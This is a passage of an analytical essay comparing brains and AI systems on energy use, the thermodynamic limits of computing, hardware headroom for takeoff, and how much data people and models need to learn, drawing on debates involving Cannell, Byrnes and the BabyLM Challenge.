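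As with GPT-3, though, the company can spread this energy over many copies. If 46,000 copies each do the work of one person, the training energy per copy equals the energy one brain uses. With a million copies, it falls to 0.24 megawatt-hours per copy, less than a twentieth of what the brain uses.

This favours the machine too much, because models go out of date. A person might work 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, so the 5.3 megawatt-hours used in their upbringing come to about 66 watt-hours per hour of work. If a company replaces a model after one year, about 400,000 copies would have to work day and night until then to bring the training energy per working hour down to the same level. A popular model could plausibly reach that number, though a specialised one might not. The calculation also leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can add a lot to the energy used to develop a model.

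### Hardware modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips are designed to reduce the energy spent moving numbers by copying features of the nervous system. Their units typically exchange spikes, do work only when a spike arrives and keep memory close to where they use it. Chiel and colleagues point to Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNcloud's machines as examples.

Their main technical argument is that sparse connections save energy. In an ordinary network layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so doubling the number of units in both quadruples the number of connections. A neuron in the brain's cognitive areas has about 10,000 possible inputs, and this number doesn't have to rise when the brain gets larger. Energy use therefore grows with the square of the number of units in a dense artificial network, but only in proportion to the number of neurons in a brain. Ordinary AI already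 gets some of this saving. According to Tom's Hardware, leading language models have stopped using every parameter for each piece of text and now use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network is active at a time.

*Beyond scaling* also argues, from comparative anatomy, that as brains and AI systems grow, the resources they need for communication increase faster than those they need for computation, which eventually limits their size. It compares the strategies of different animals to AI designs, likening small distilled models to rodents and mixtures of experts to primates. The parallel is suggestive, but fitting nerve fibres into a skull and reducing the computation needed to compare every word with every other word are different problems, and a solution to one may not help with the other.

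Toyoizumi and colleagues focus more on how the brain organises its work. They note that it uses nearly the same energy whatever it is doing, which agrees with Jamadar's figure of 5 percent. They suggest that it saves effort during active tasks by using what it does at rest. They recommend borrowing such principles where useful, rather than imitating biology for its own sake.

These proposals have not been demonstrated. Chiel and colleagues state that they generated and analysed no data, and they concede that spikes and sparse activity would bring little benefit on present GPUs. New hardware would have to come first. *Photonic‐Enabled Energy‐Efficient Transparent Neuromorphic Computing Devices*, a review of chips that work with light, reports that current neuromorphic hardware generally still uses more energy than biological nervous systems, despite claims of low power consumption. The brain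 is good evidence that much more efficient hardware is physically possible, but it is little help in predicting how soon a company could sell it.

To support their case, Chiel and colleagues also claim that running ChatGPT 3.5 cost about $700,000 a day in energy. This is hard to believe. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $700,000 buys 7 million kilowatt-hours, or about 290 megawatts of continuous power. At 0.34 watt-hours per query, that is enough for 20 billion queries a day, more than two for every person on Earth. The figure probably includes the cost of the computers.

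### What would the electricity cost?

Suppose that machines stay far less efficient than brains. Steven Byrnes argues that it wouldn't matter much. If a machine did the work of a human brain on 1,000 times the power, it would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost:

20 kilowatts × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour = $2 per hour

This is less than a third of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A company that could use such a machine in place of an engineer or a lawyer wouldn't be put off by $2 an hour, or by $4 if the price of electricity doubled. But at 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is more than many people earn, and at a million times it would cost $2,000 an hour.

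We can combine this with the first table to estimate the power needed to match a brain. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, Rubin chips running at their peak 16-bit speed would need 625 watts, which costs about 6 cents an hour. At 10^17 they would need 62.5 kilowatts, or about $6 an hour. The price becomes prohibitive only if every neuron needs its own deep network, which would take 1.25 gigawatts and cost $125,000 an hour. Stiefel and Coggan's forecast is higher still, and like the deep-network estimate, it assumes that a machine has to imitate neurons.

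Electricity is also a small part of what such a machine would cost. Twenty kilowatts can power eight Rubin chips. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the building, and lasted five years (both figures are guesses), the hardware would cost about $9 an hour, over four times the electricity bill. Byrnes expects the world to run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity, and thinks making more chips is much harder than making enough solar panels to power them.

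Cannell largely agreed but raised two objections. The first was that robots have to carry their power supply. A machine that draws 20 kilowatts would drain a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery in three hours, even without moving. A robot could use a remote computer instead if it had a fast, reliable connection. The second was that electricity supply limits the number of machines. The world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity, and even if all of it went to 20-kilowatt machines, it would support at most 250 million of them.

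### How fast can anyone supply the power?

Cannell's second objection shows why energy could delay AI even if electricity is cheap. The price per kilowatt-hour measures the cost of one more unit of electricity where there is spare supply, not how long a company has to wait for another gigawatt. A large data centre needs a grid connection, transformers, often new power lines and sometimes a new power station, each of which can take years. A company willing to pay ten times the usual price may still have chips sitting in a warehouse because it has nowhere to plug them in.

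A million Rubin chips, at 2,500 watts each, need 2.5 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. When Byrnes said that chips would run out before electricity did, Nvidia was making only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year, by Cannell's estimate. As Nvidia and its rivals make more chips, and each chip draws more power, it becomes less safe to assume that electricity will keep up.

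Altman dismisses worries about the energy used by each query, but he told The Indian Express that the concern about energy is real "not per query, but in total", and that the world needs to move to nuclear, wind or solar power very quickly. He also called it "ridiculous" to put data centres in space at present, and said they won't matter at scale this decade.

The Indian Express reports that the Trump administration and several state governors signed a pact in January 2026 that calls on technology companies to pay for new power plants on the PJM grid, which serves a large part of the eastern United States. The pact is mainly about who pays, which may protect households from higher bills and make new plants easier to approve, but it doesn't speed up the delivery of turbines or transformers.

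Chiel and colleagues make a much stronger claim about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. They call the progress of its "Agent 4" system "very likely physically impossible" on present chips because of the energy alone. They give no calculation for that system, and the estimate of AI's power needs that they cite, from Stiefel and Coggan, is for simulating neurons in detail, which nothing in the scenario requires Agent 4 to do. So they haven't shown that its progress is impossible. The scenario might still need more power than companies could connect in the time, but showing this would require figures for the number of copies, the power per copy and the speed of construction.

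Those figures matter more for forecasts of when AI will replace much of the workforce than for forecasts of when the first AGI will arrive. A single 100-megawatt site could run 5,000 of Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machines, so power supply is unlikely to stop a company from running the first AGI. Running 10 million would take 200 gigawatts, about 40 percent of the electricity that the United States generates on average. If the machines needed that much power, it would take many years to build enough power plants for them to replace a large part of the workforce, however cheap each machine was to run.

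Power could delay the first AGI only by slowing down training or research. Electricity is affordable here too, since 240 gigawatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost $24 million. The obstacle is that a run with ten times the computation needs ten times the power, ten times as long, or better chips. Chips are improving. According to Tom's Hardware, a Rubin GPU trains 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor with 4-bit numbers, but it also draws more power, so the gain per joule is smaller.

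The length of the delay depends on how much more computation AGI needs. If chips double their FLOP per joule every two years and the power available for the largest training run doubles every year, the largest run grows by a factor of 2.8 each year and becomes 100 times larger in 4.4 years. If the power supply stopped growing, the same increase would take 13 years. But if AGI needs only three times as much computation as today's largest runs, the delay without growth in power is about two years, and if better methods can make up the difference, there may be no delay.

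## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computing, and what would follow?

Chips can't keep doubling their FLOP per joule forever, because some steps in computing release a minimum amount of heat whatever the hardware. How close the brain comes to that minimum matters for takeoff. Machines that match the brain's efficiency may still have a million-fold improvement ahead of them if the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires, but they will have little room left to improve if the brain is near the limit.

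### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Before the erasure the cell can be in either of two states, and afterwards in only one. Entropy depends on the number of possible states, W, through the formula S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit therefore lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero.

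The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. This gives:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts could then erase at most:

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21) = 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second

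Copying one bit over another also counts as an erasure. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes explains that two bits have four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) before the copying and only two (00 and 11) after it. Moving a bit has no such minimum energy. Byrnes's deliberately silly example is that all the data on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. A reversible computer, which never erases anything, could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

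If the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, the range Jacob Cannell works with, each operation uses as much energy as 7 million to 70 million erasures would at the limit. So if a synapse had to erase only one bit per spike, the brain would be about seven orders of magnitude from the limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, claimed in 2021 that the gap between the brain and the physical limits was about six orders of magnitude. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) puts it at one order "or so". Most of the disagreement is over what a synapse has to do and which kinds of hardware to consider.

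### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell starts from reliability, because heat can flip a bit. The chance that the bit ends up in the wrong state is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates the two states. At 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), close to the Landauer limit, Cannell gives an error rate of 49 percent, which makes the bit useless. At 0.1 electronvolts the rate is 1 percent. A chip with 10 billion transistors that switch a billion times a second needs a far lower error rate, so he allows about 1 electronvolt per reliable bit, some 50 times the limit. He gives an error rate of 10^-25 at that energy. The formula gives about 10^-17 at room temperature, and 10^-25 would take 1.5 electronvolts, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

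The next step is the wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit to the next one and pay for it again. At 1 electronvolt per tile, this comes to about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and at 0.1 electronvolts it comes to about 10. Measured values for wires on chips lie in the same range, and Cannell took this as strong support for the model. He then applied it to the brain's wiring, which his figures put at about 10^18 nanometres, or a million kilometres:

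10 bits per second × 10^18 nanometres × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

Less reliable signals might take 0.1 watts.

The last step is the arithmetic at the synapse. Cannell assumes that a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength in analogue form, with the number of charged particles representing the size of the result. With N particles, the random error in the count is about √N, so the result is accurate to about one part in √N. An accuracy of 8 bits, or one part in 256, takes 256², or about 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each multiplication uses 10^-15 joules, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.

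Wires and arithmetic together therefore need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain runs on 10 watts, so on his figures it uses 5 to 50 times the minimum.

Cannell's estimate for arithmetic is very sensitive to his choice of 8-bit accuracy. At 5 bits, which measurements of synapses in the hippocampus suggest, the same formula gives about 1,000 particles, and the energy falls by a factor of 64. Cannell defends 8 bits by arguing that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, and that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. His number of particles is also close to the number of ions that cross the membrane when a typical synapse receives a signal, though this doesn't show that the synapse needs that many.

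Yudkowsky doubted that the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit. He pointed out that a single spike releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter at a synapse and lets thousands of ions flow into the next cell, and that the cells then have to pump everything back. Each of these steps is irreversible. Cannell answered that the synapse does far more than switch one bit, since it stores a value, multiplies by it and updates it.

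### Does a reliable bit have to cost 50 times the limit?

In April 2023 a pseudonymous critic, DaemonicSigil, argued that none of Cannell's three steps follows from thermodynamics. A computer may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit securely, but it doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. The multiplication doesn't have to be analogue either. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so multiplying them digitally and then erasing them takes at least 16 × 0.02, or 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. The wires could also, in principle, be superconducting.

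DaemonicSigil later backed up the first point with a calculation. It models a bit as a particle in one of two wells, left for 0 and right for 1, with a wall between them. Abruptly raising the right-hand well by 50 kT erases the bit, but a particle there falls into the left well and releases all that energy as heat. Much less heat is released if the wall is lowered first and the right-hand well is then raised slowly. The particle nearly always moves to the left while the wells still differ only a little. By the time the right-hand well is high enough to make an error very unlikely, it is almost certainly empty, and raising an empty well takes no energy. The average heat released can therefore get close to kT ln 2, however reliable the erasure.

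Cannell objected that the wall is made of particles, so moving it reliably must use as much energy as the erasure was supposed to save. DaemonicSigil replied that the wall moves the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit was, so it produces no new information to erase. That answer seems right, because Landauer's own analysis also moves the wells without adding an energy requirement for doing so.

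The method has practical drawbacks, though. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whose work both sides had cited, agreed that more complicated ways of erasing can beat the 1-electronvolt figure in theory, but said that they generally take longer and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. *Refining Landauer’s Stack* (Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain why ordinary chips do worse. It studied erasure under time-symmetric control, where the driving signal looks the same forwards and backwards, like the regular pulses of a chip's clock, and found that reliable erasure then takes far more energy than Landauer's limit. This result doesn't apply to DaemonicSigil's method, because its steps come in a different order when reversed. So 50 times the limit is a fair figure for the kind of computers we build, but physics doesn't require it.

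### Do wires have a minimum cost?

The argument about wires was more one-sided. Another pseudonymous critic, spxtr, pointed out that the heat from a wire's electrical resistance is unrelated to Landauer's limit. A constant current can heat a wire a great deal while carrying no information. The losses measured on chips depend on the wire's material, thickness and voltage, and an engineer can change any of these without changing Cannell's two inputs, the energy of a bit and the length of a tile. On this view, the match between his model and the measurements does not prove that there is a limit.

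Byrnes showed where the measured values come from. A chip sends a bit by setting a whole wire to one of two voltages. The wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, which takes energy to charge. On average the wire has to charge or discharge for half the bits, so:

energy per bit = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

With his round figures of 8.9 × 10^-11 farads per metre and 0.5 volts, this gives 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The model has no tiles, yet its result is nearly the same as Cannell's lower figure.

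The wires run at 0.5 volts because transistors don't switch reliably on much less. The wires alone could carry a readable signal at about 0.0007 volts. Since the energy depends on the square of the voltage, running them at that level would cut their losses by a factor of about 500,000. This would require a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch. Byrnes describes several candidates, such as a mechanical arm that carries many charges at once, and thinks some are physically sound, but he isn't "holding [his] breath" for any of them to reach commercial chips.

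Ege Erdil thought the tiles were unphysical, but he suspected that any attempt to beat Cannell's figures by a large factor would fail for some reason. He suggested checking the figures against a real cable. spxtr did the calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable that loses about nine-tenths of a 1-watt signal. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits per second, so it would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure.

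Cannell replied that he meant the very thin wires inside chips, and that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, far more than spxtr calculated. spxtr noted that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. But even Cannell's cable figures are below 10 femtojoules, so both sides' figures imply that a thick wire can use less energy than the tile model predicts.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cannell called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable and wrote that he had meant a trade-off between energy, size and speed. Larger wires or light can transmit a bit using less energy, but they take up space that a dense chip or brain doesn't have. He still thought it significant that evolution and engineers, working with very different materials, had arrived at similar energies for a given size of wire. This claim is more reasonable than the original but much weaker, because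 two designs can have similar energies for reasons that a third could avoid.

### What the contest settled

Much of this exchange took place in a contest that Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He offered to pay for serious scrutiny of Cannell's technical claims and to reward entries that moved the debate forward, without judging who was right. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Erdil won $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the money. Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but he ended up much more sceptical. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he described himself as a layman.

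By the end of the contest, nobody was defending the claim that thermodynamics alone puts the brain near a limit. Cannell said he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and accepted that he should say so every time. The two sides still disagreed about how much conventional hardware can improve. Byrnes thinks large energy savings in wires are possible but very hard, while Cannell thinks computers as small and fast as ours have little left to gain. Cannell's estimate also doesn't establish how much computation thinking requires, because it is for a machine that performs the brain's synaptic operations one by one, and a machine might think without doing that.

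Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates the efficiency limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all present chips. The model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for sending data along wires, and allows for uncertainty in both. This is a better basis for forecasting chip efficiency than the brain is, because it directly estimates how far chips can improve.

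### Headroom and takeoff

Headroom is the improvement still available after machines reach parity with the brain. Cannell reasons that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware can improve by another factor of a million after parity. He estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at the current rate of progress, which means one doubling a year. He thinks AI doing its own research could make it happen much sooner, which would be a fast takeoff. If the brain is near the limits, reaching parity uses up most of the possible improvement and takeoff is slower.

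How much hardware can still improve does affect how far machines can go in the long run. If AI received 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the electricity the world generates, it could run 500 million minds at 1 kilowatt each, roughly what Cannell estimated for a brain-sized model on GPUs. At the brain's own 10 watts, the same power would run 50 billion. If engineers could improve on the brain by another factor of a million, it would run 50 quadrillion. That last number depends heavily on whether Cannell or Yudkowsky is right about the limits.

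Hardware headroom matters much less in the first months or years after parity. Byrnes replied to Cannell that an AI could improve quickly through better code, more training or more chips, all of which are faster than designing and manufacturing a better kind of chip. If a fast takeoff means days, weeks or a few months, better kinds of chip would arrive too late to contribute much. A lack of hardware headroom therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. To rule it out, Cannell would also need to show that the software has little headroom, and he admits that his argument for this is softer and less quantitative.

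Efficiency near the limit wouldn't stop machines from thinking fast, either. Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at the brain's speed would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster. It would then complete a year of thought in under nine hours, using the same 88 kilowatt-hours as at the slower speed. Cooling it would be harder, but data centres already remove far more heat than that.

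### Birds, planes and the date of parity

Cannell also writes that if brains are efficient, AGI first becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend of shrinking transistors. But by his own estimate, a machine could be as capable as a brain without being as efficient, so this doesn't follow. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he accepts that his 1-kilowatt minds would be 100 times less efficient than a brain and says that this hardly matters, because human workers cost so much more than the energy they use. He thinks we don't yet know the right algorithms, and that if we did, "we would be training AGI right now".

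Another commenter there compared brains to birds. Birds fly a long way per calorie, but a plane can burn cheap fuel and beat any bird from New York to London. Similarly, the brain evolved when food was scarce and cooling was difficult, but someone who wants more computing power can plug in a second GPU.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, gives the fullest version of this comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient things even where a crude design would do nearly as well for human purposes. If a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI, our brains would still look just as they do.

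An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. We would expect to find an efficient brain whether AI is easy or hard, so finding one should barely change our minds in either direction.

Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic around 1900 who lists everything that birds can do and engineers can't explain, such as soaring for hours without flapping. The list would have been accurate, but a poor way to predict when the first aeroplane would fly. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. Engineers needed enough power, but once they had it, they could do without most of the bird's refinements.

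We can't infer from one case how often this happens, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. Readers of the essay gave reasons to think flight was unusually easy. Evolution produced flight separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but produced human-level intelligence only once. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging precedent, since physicists know how stars do it and which quantities matter, but still have no working power station. These replies don't refute his main point, that a sceptic has to name a property of the brain and show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon. Energy efficiency doesn't meet the first condition, at least for an AI that can stay plugged in.

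Chip limits could still delay parity if AGI needs far more computation than companies can now afford, but the delay would be modest. At the growth rates assumed earlier for power and chips, the largest training run grows a hundredfold in 4.4 years. If chips stopped improving today and power alone kept doubling every year, the same growth would take 6.6 years.

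## How much data do people and models need to learn the same thing?

Language models are known for needing far more data than people, but estimates of the difference vary widely. By one count, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes in a million times as much data as a person, while by another, a twelve-year-old has already taken in more than the model.

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up three quantities. The first is the data a learner needs to become competent when it starts from nothing, like a network with random weights. (A baby is the nearest human case, though evolution gives it a head start.) The second is the extra data a learner that already knows a lot needs to add a skill, as when an adult learns to drive. The third is the data a trained learner needs to pick up something new within a single session, such as the rules of a card game. A few examples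 may be enough. When a language model learns this way, researchers call it in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it picks up comes from the text in its context window.

### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, this comes to 210 million words in 18 years, which he rounds to 200 million. A common figure for a twelve-year-old is 100 million words.

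Developers count a model's training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel treats tokens and words as equal, which makes little difference here because a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Among models with published figures, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

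Forty trillion tokens is 200,000 times what an adult has heard and read, and 400,000 times what a twelve-year-old has. Twenty trillion would be 100,000 times the adult figure. Patel's estimate of a gap "close to a million fold" fits only the top of his own range.

Other estimates range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition held in 2023, says that language models typically need roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) estimates that young children learn from 10 million to 100 million words and many current models from 10^12 to 10^13, which makes the gap 10,000-fold to a millionfold.

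None of these ratios compares models and people at the same level of performance. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no twelve-year-old can do. It also makes mistakes a twelve-year-old wouldn't. So the ratios measure how much more text a model gets, not how much more it would need to learn what a child learns.

### Counting what the senses take in

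Children learn from more than words. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, estimated how much a four-year-old has seen. He took 2 million optic-nerve fibres, 10 bytes per second for each, and 16,000 waking hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds:

2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 5.8 × 10^7 seconds = 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

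He compared this with a training text of 10^13 tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the child has taken in nearly 60 times as much data as the model.

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes per second per fibre is too high. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) measured the signals that guinea-pig retinas send in response to natural scenes. It estimated that a human retina, with about a million output fibres, sends 10 million bits per second. That is 10 bits per second per fibre, compared with LeCun's 80.

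The two eyes also see mostly the same things. If the second eye adds 20 percent, the total is 12 million bits per second. A twelve-year-old has been awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds, so:

1.2 × 10^7 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

Forty trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits each, take up 6.4 × 10^14 bits, about a quarter of what the child receives. But text is easy to compress. If each character carries about one bit of information and a token has four characters, the text contains only 1.6 × 10^14 bits. This is the better figure for the comparison, because Koch and colleagues also measured information rather than storage space. By this measure, the child receives 15 times as much information as the text contains, or about one order of magnitude more.

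Patel gets the opposite result when he includes the senses. He estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood would come to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if it were converted as images and sound are for a model. One hundred billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second.

| Unit | Person | Model | Who takes in more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens of language, to adulthood | 2 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^13 | Model, by 200,000 times |
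| Sensory tokens, to adulthood (within Patel's range) | 10^11 | 4 × 10^13 | Model, by 400 times |
| Bits at LeCun's rate, to age 12, against stored text | 3.2 × 10^16 | 6.4 × 10^14 | Person, by 50 times |
| Bits at the rate from Koch and colleagues, to age 12, against information in text | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | Person, by 15 times |

The second and fourth rows describe much the same experience but differ by a factor of several thousand. Each token stands for tens of thousands of bits leaving the retina, so converting to tokens assumes that nearly all the detail is useless for learning. That may be true, since a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, but nobody knows how much of the signal the brain learns from. The table also leaves out the images and video that many frontier models train on, so it understates how much data those models use.

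### Blind and deaf people

Patel's main reply to the sensory count is that people who can't see or hear have the same general intelligence as everyone else. They may lack abilities tied to the missing sense, but they learn to reason, plan and hold jobs. So the enormous amount of visual data most people take in can't be what makes them intelligent.

By one rough estimate, vision supplies more than 99 percent of the bits that reach the brain. If so, a twelve-year-old blind from birth has taken in about 2.4 × 10^13 bits through the other senses, a seventh of the information in the model's text. But estimates of vision's share vary a lot. If the other senses together carry as much as vision, the blind child has taken in far more information than the model's text contains.

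Deafblind people are an even stronger case, because they depend mostly on touch. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned English from words spelled into her hand and took a university degree. But she could see and hear until then, and there is less evidence about people deafblind from birth.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This claim is less convincing, because he cites no study for it and a child whose parents sign may see as much language as a hearing child hears.

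I think the argument from blindness works against anyone who says that people have had more data than models and therefore aren't efficient learners.

It doesn't prove that experience beyond words is unnecessary, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets answers to questions, and a model reading text does none of that.

### What can a model learn from 100 million words?

A better test is to give a model about as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track. The larger limit is about how many words a person might encounter in 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. The 2026 rules keep both limits and add a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues,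 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score around 90 percent, and their combined answers score 96 percent.

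A model can learn most everyday grammar from as many words as a child hears, but it does much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. For example, to turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, you have to move the second "is" to the front, and a learner who has learned to move the first will get it wrong. Small models barely beat chance on tests of question formation, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

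The models also train on more words than the limit suggests. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in the 100-million-word track could train a model on their text up to ten times, for a total of a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had earlier defended unlimited repetition by arguing that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way.

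Progress has been uneven. In the 100-million-word track, none of the leading entries that Charpentier and colleagues list beat the method that won in 2024. The best of them averaged 39.0 across all the tests, against 43.5 for the best version of the older method. In the 10-million-word track, the best new models beat the older method, averaging 42.3 against its 37.4.

Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of words. This is partly a limitation of BLiMP, which can't measure what else Llama gained from the extra words. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, every entry scored below both Llama and people. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks an unwritten rule of conversation, such as the rule that remarks should be relevant.

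Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the first challenge, conclude that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for a human mind. Bazin and colleagues stress that the models still don't match people consistently on any grammar test. Both conclusions fit a model that scores 86 percent where a person scores 90. For everyday grammar, the gap in data is far smaller than 200,000-fold. For question formation, no one can estimate the gap, because training on more words didn't help within the range these studies tried.

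Even the number of words is a crude measure, because models trained on the same number can learn different things. Feng and Frank trained small models on 100,000 words each, transcribed from recordings in the homes of 16 children. Every model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes, mostly because of differences in vocabulary, such as names and household words. Their grammar scores hardly differed. Mixing speech from up to 18 children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, made the models better at predicting speech from all the homes but didn't clearly improve their grammar.

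### Two hours of Atari, and thousands of years of StarCraft

Games allow a cleaner comparison, because we can measure experience in hours of play. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a system 100,000 steps in each of 26 old video games, which is about two hours of play per game. Researchers then compare its score with a person's:

normalised score = (system − random play) ÷ (person − random play)

A system that plays as well as the person scores 1, and one that presses buttons at random scores 0.

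*EfficientZero V2* (Wang et al., 2024) reports a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for a system that started with no knowledge of the games. By both averages it learned faster than people, but a few games raise the mean a lot. In Asterix the system scored about 62,000 points against the person's 8,500, while in Private Eye it scored 100 against about 70,000. It beat the person in 15 of the 26 games. In nine of the others, the person also beat every comparable system the paper lists. Many of those nine games require long exploration before the player scores any points.

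The two hours don't include everything the system learned from. EfficientZero V2 also builds its own model of each game, uses it to try out moves before making them, and goes over old play repeatedly. We should leave this practice out when measuring how much real experience a machine needs, but include it when measuring how efficiently the machine turns experience of any kind into skill. The system looks much less impressive on the second measure. The person has an advantage too, because they learned long before the test that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad.

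AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is an extreme case of a model needing more practice than a person. It reached Grandmaster level in 2019 after two stages of training. It first imitated 971,000 human games, which would last 18.5 years at ten minutes each. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days on many computers at once. DeepMind didn't publish the total playing time, but the speeds it reported imply about 13,300 years of play. A person can become competitive with well under a year of play.

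That total covers twelve learning systems that trained side by side, so each had about 1,100 years of play. The gap is still more than a thousandfold, but the 2019 system was designed to win, and its designers had no reason to limit the number of simulated games. EfficientZero V2 shows that a system can need much less real play when its designers aim for that, though it played Atari games, which are far simpler than StarCraft.

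### Adding a skill to a trained learner

Driving is the most popular example of a gap in sample efficiency. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience.

We can check this roughly. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its self-driving software switched on. Twenty hours at 30 miles per hour is 600 miles, so Waymo's total is 330,000 times the teenager's and Tesla's is 17 million times. But if we also count the roughly 93,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake, Waymo has only about 70 times as many hours as the teenager, and Tesla about 3,600 times as many. Patel's figure therefore fits Tesla, but it fits Waymo only if we include the billions of miles its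 software has driven in simulation.

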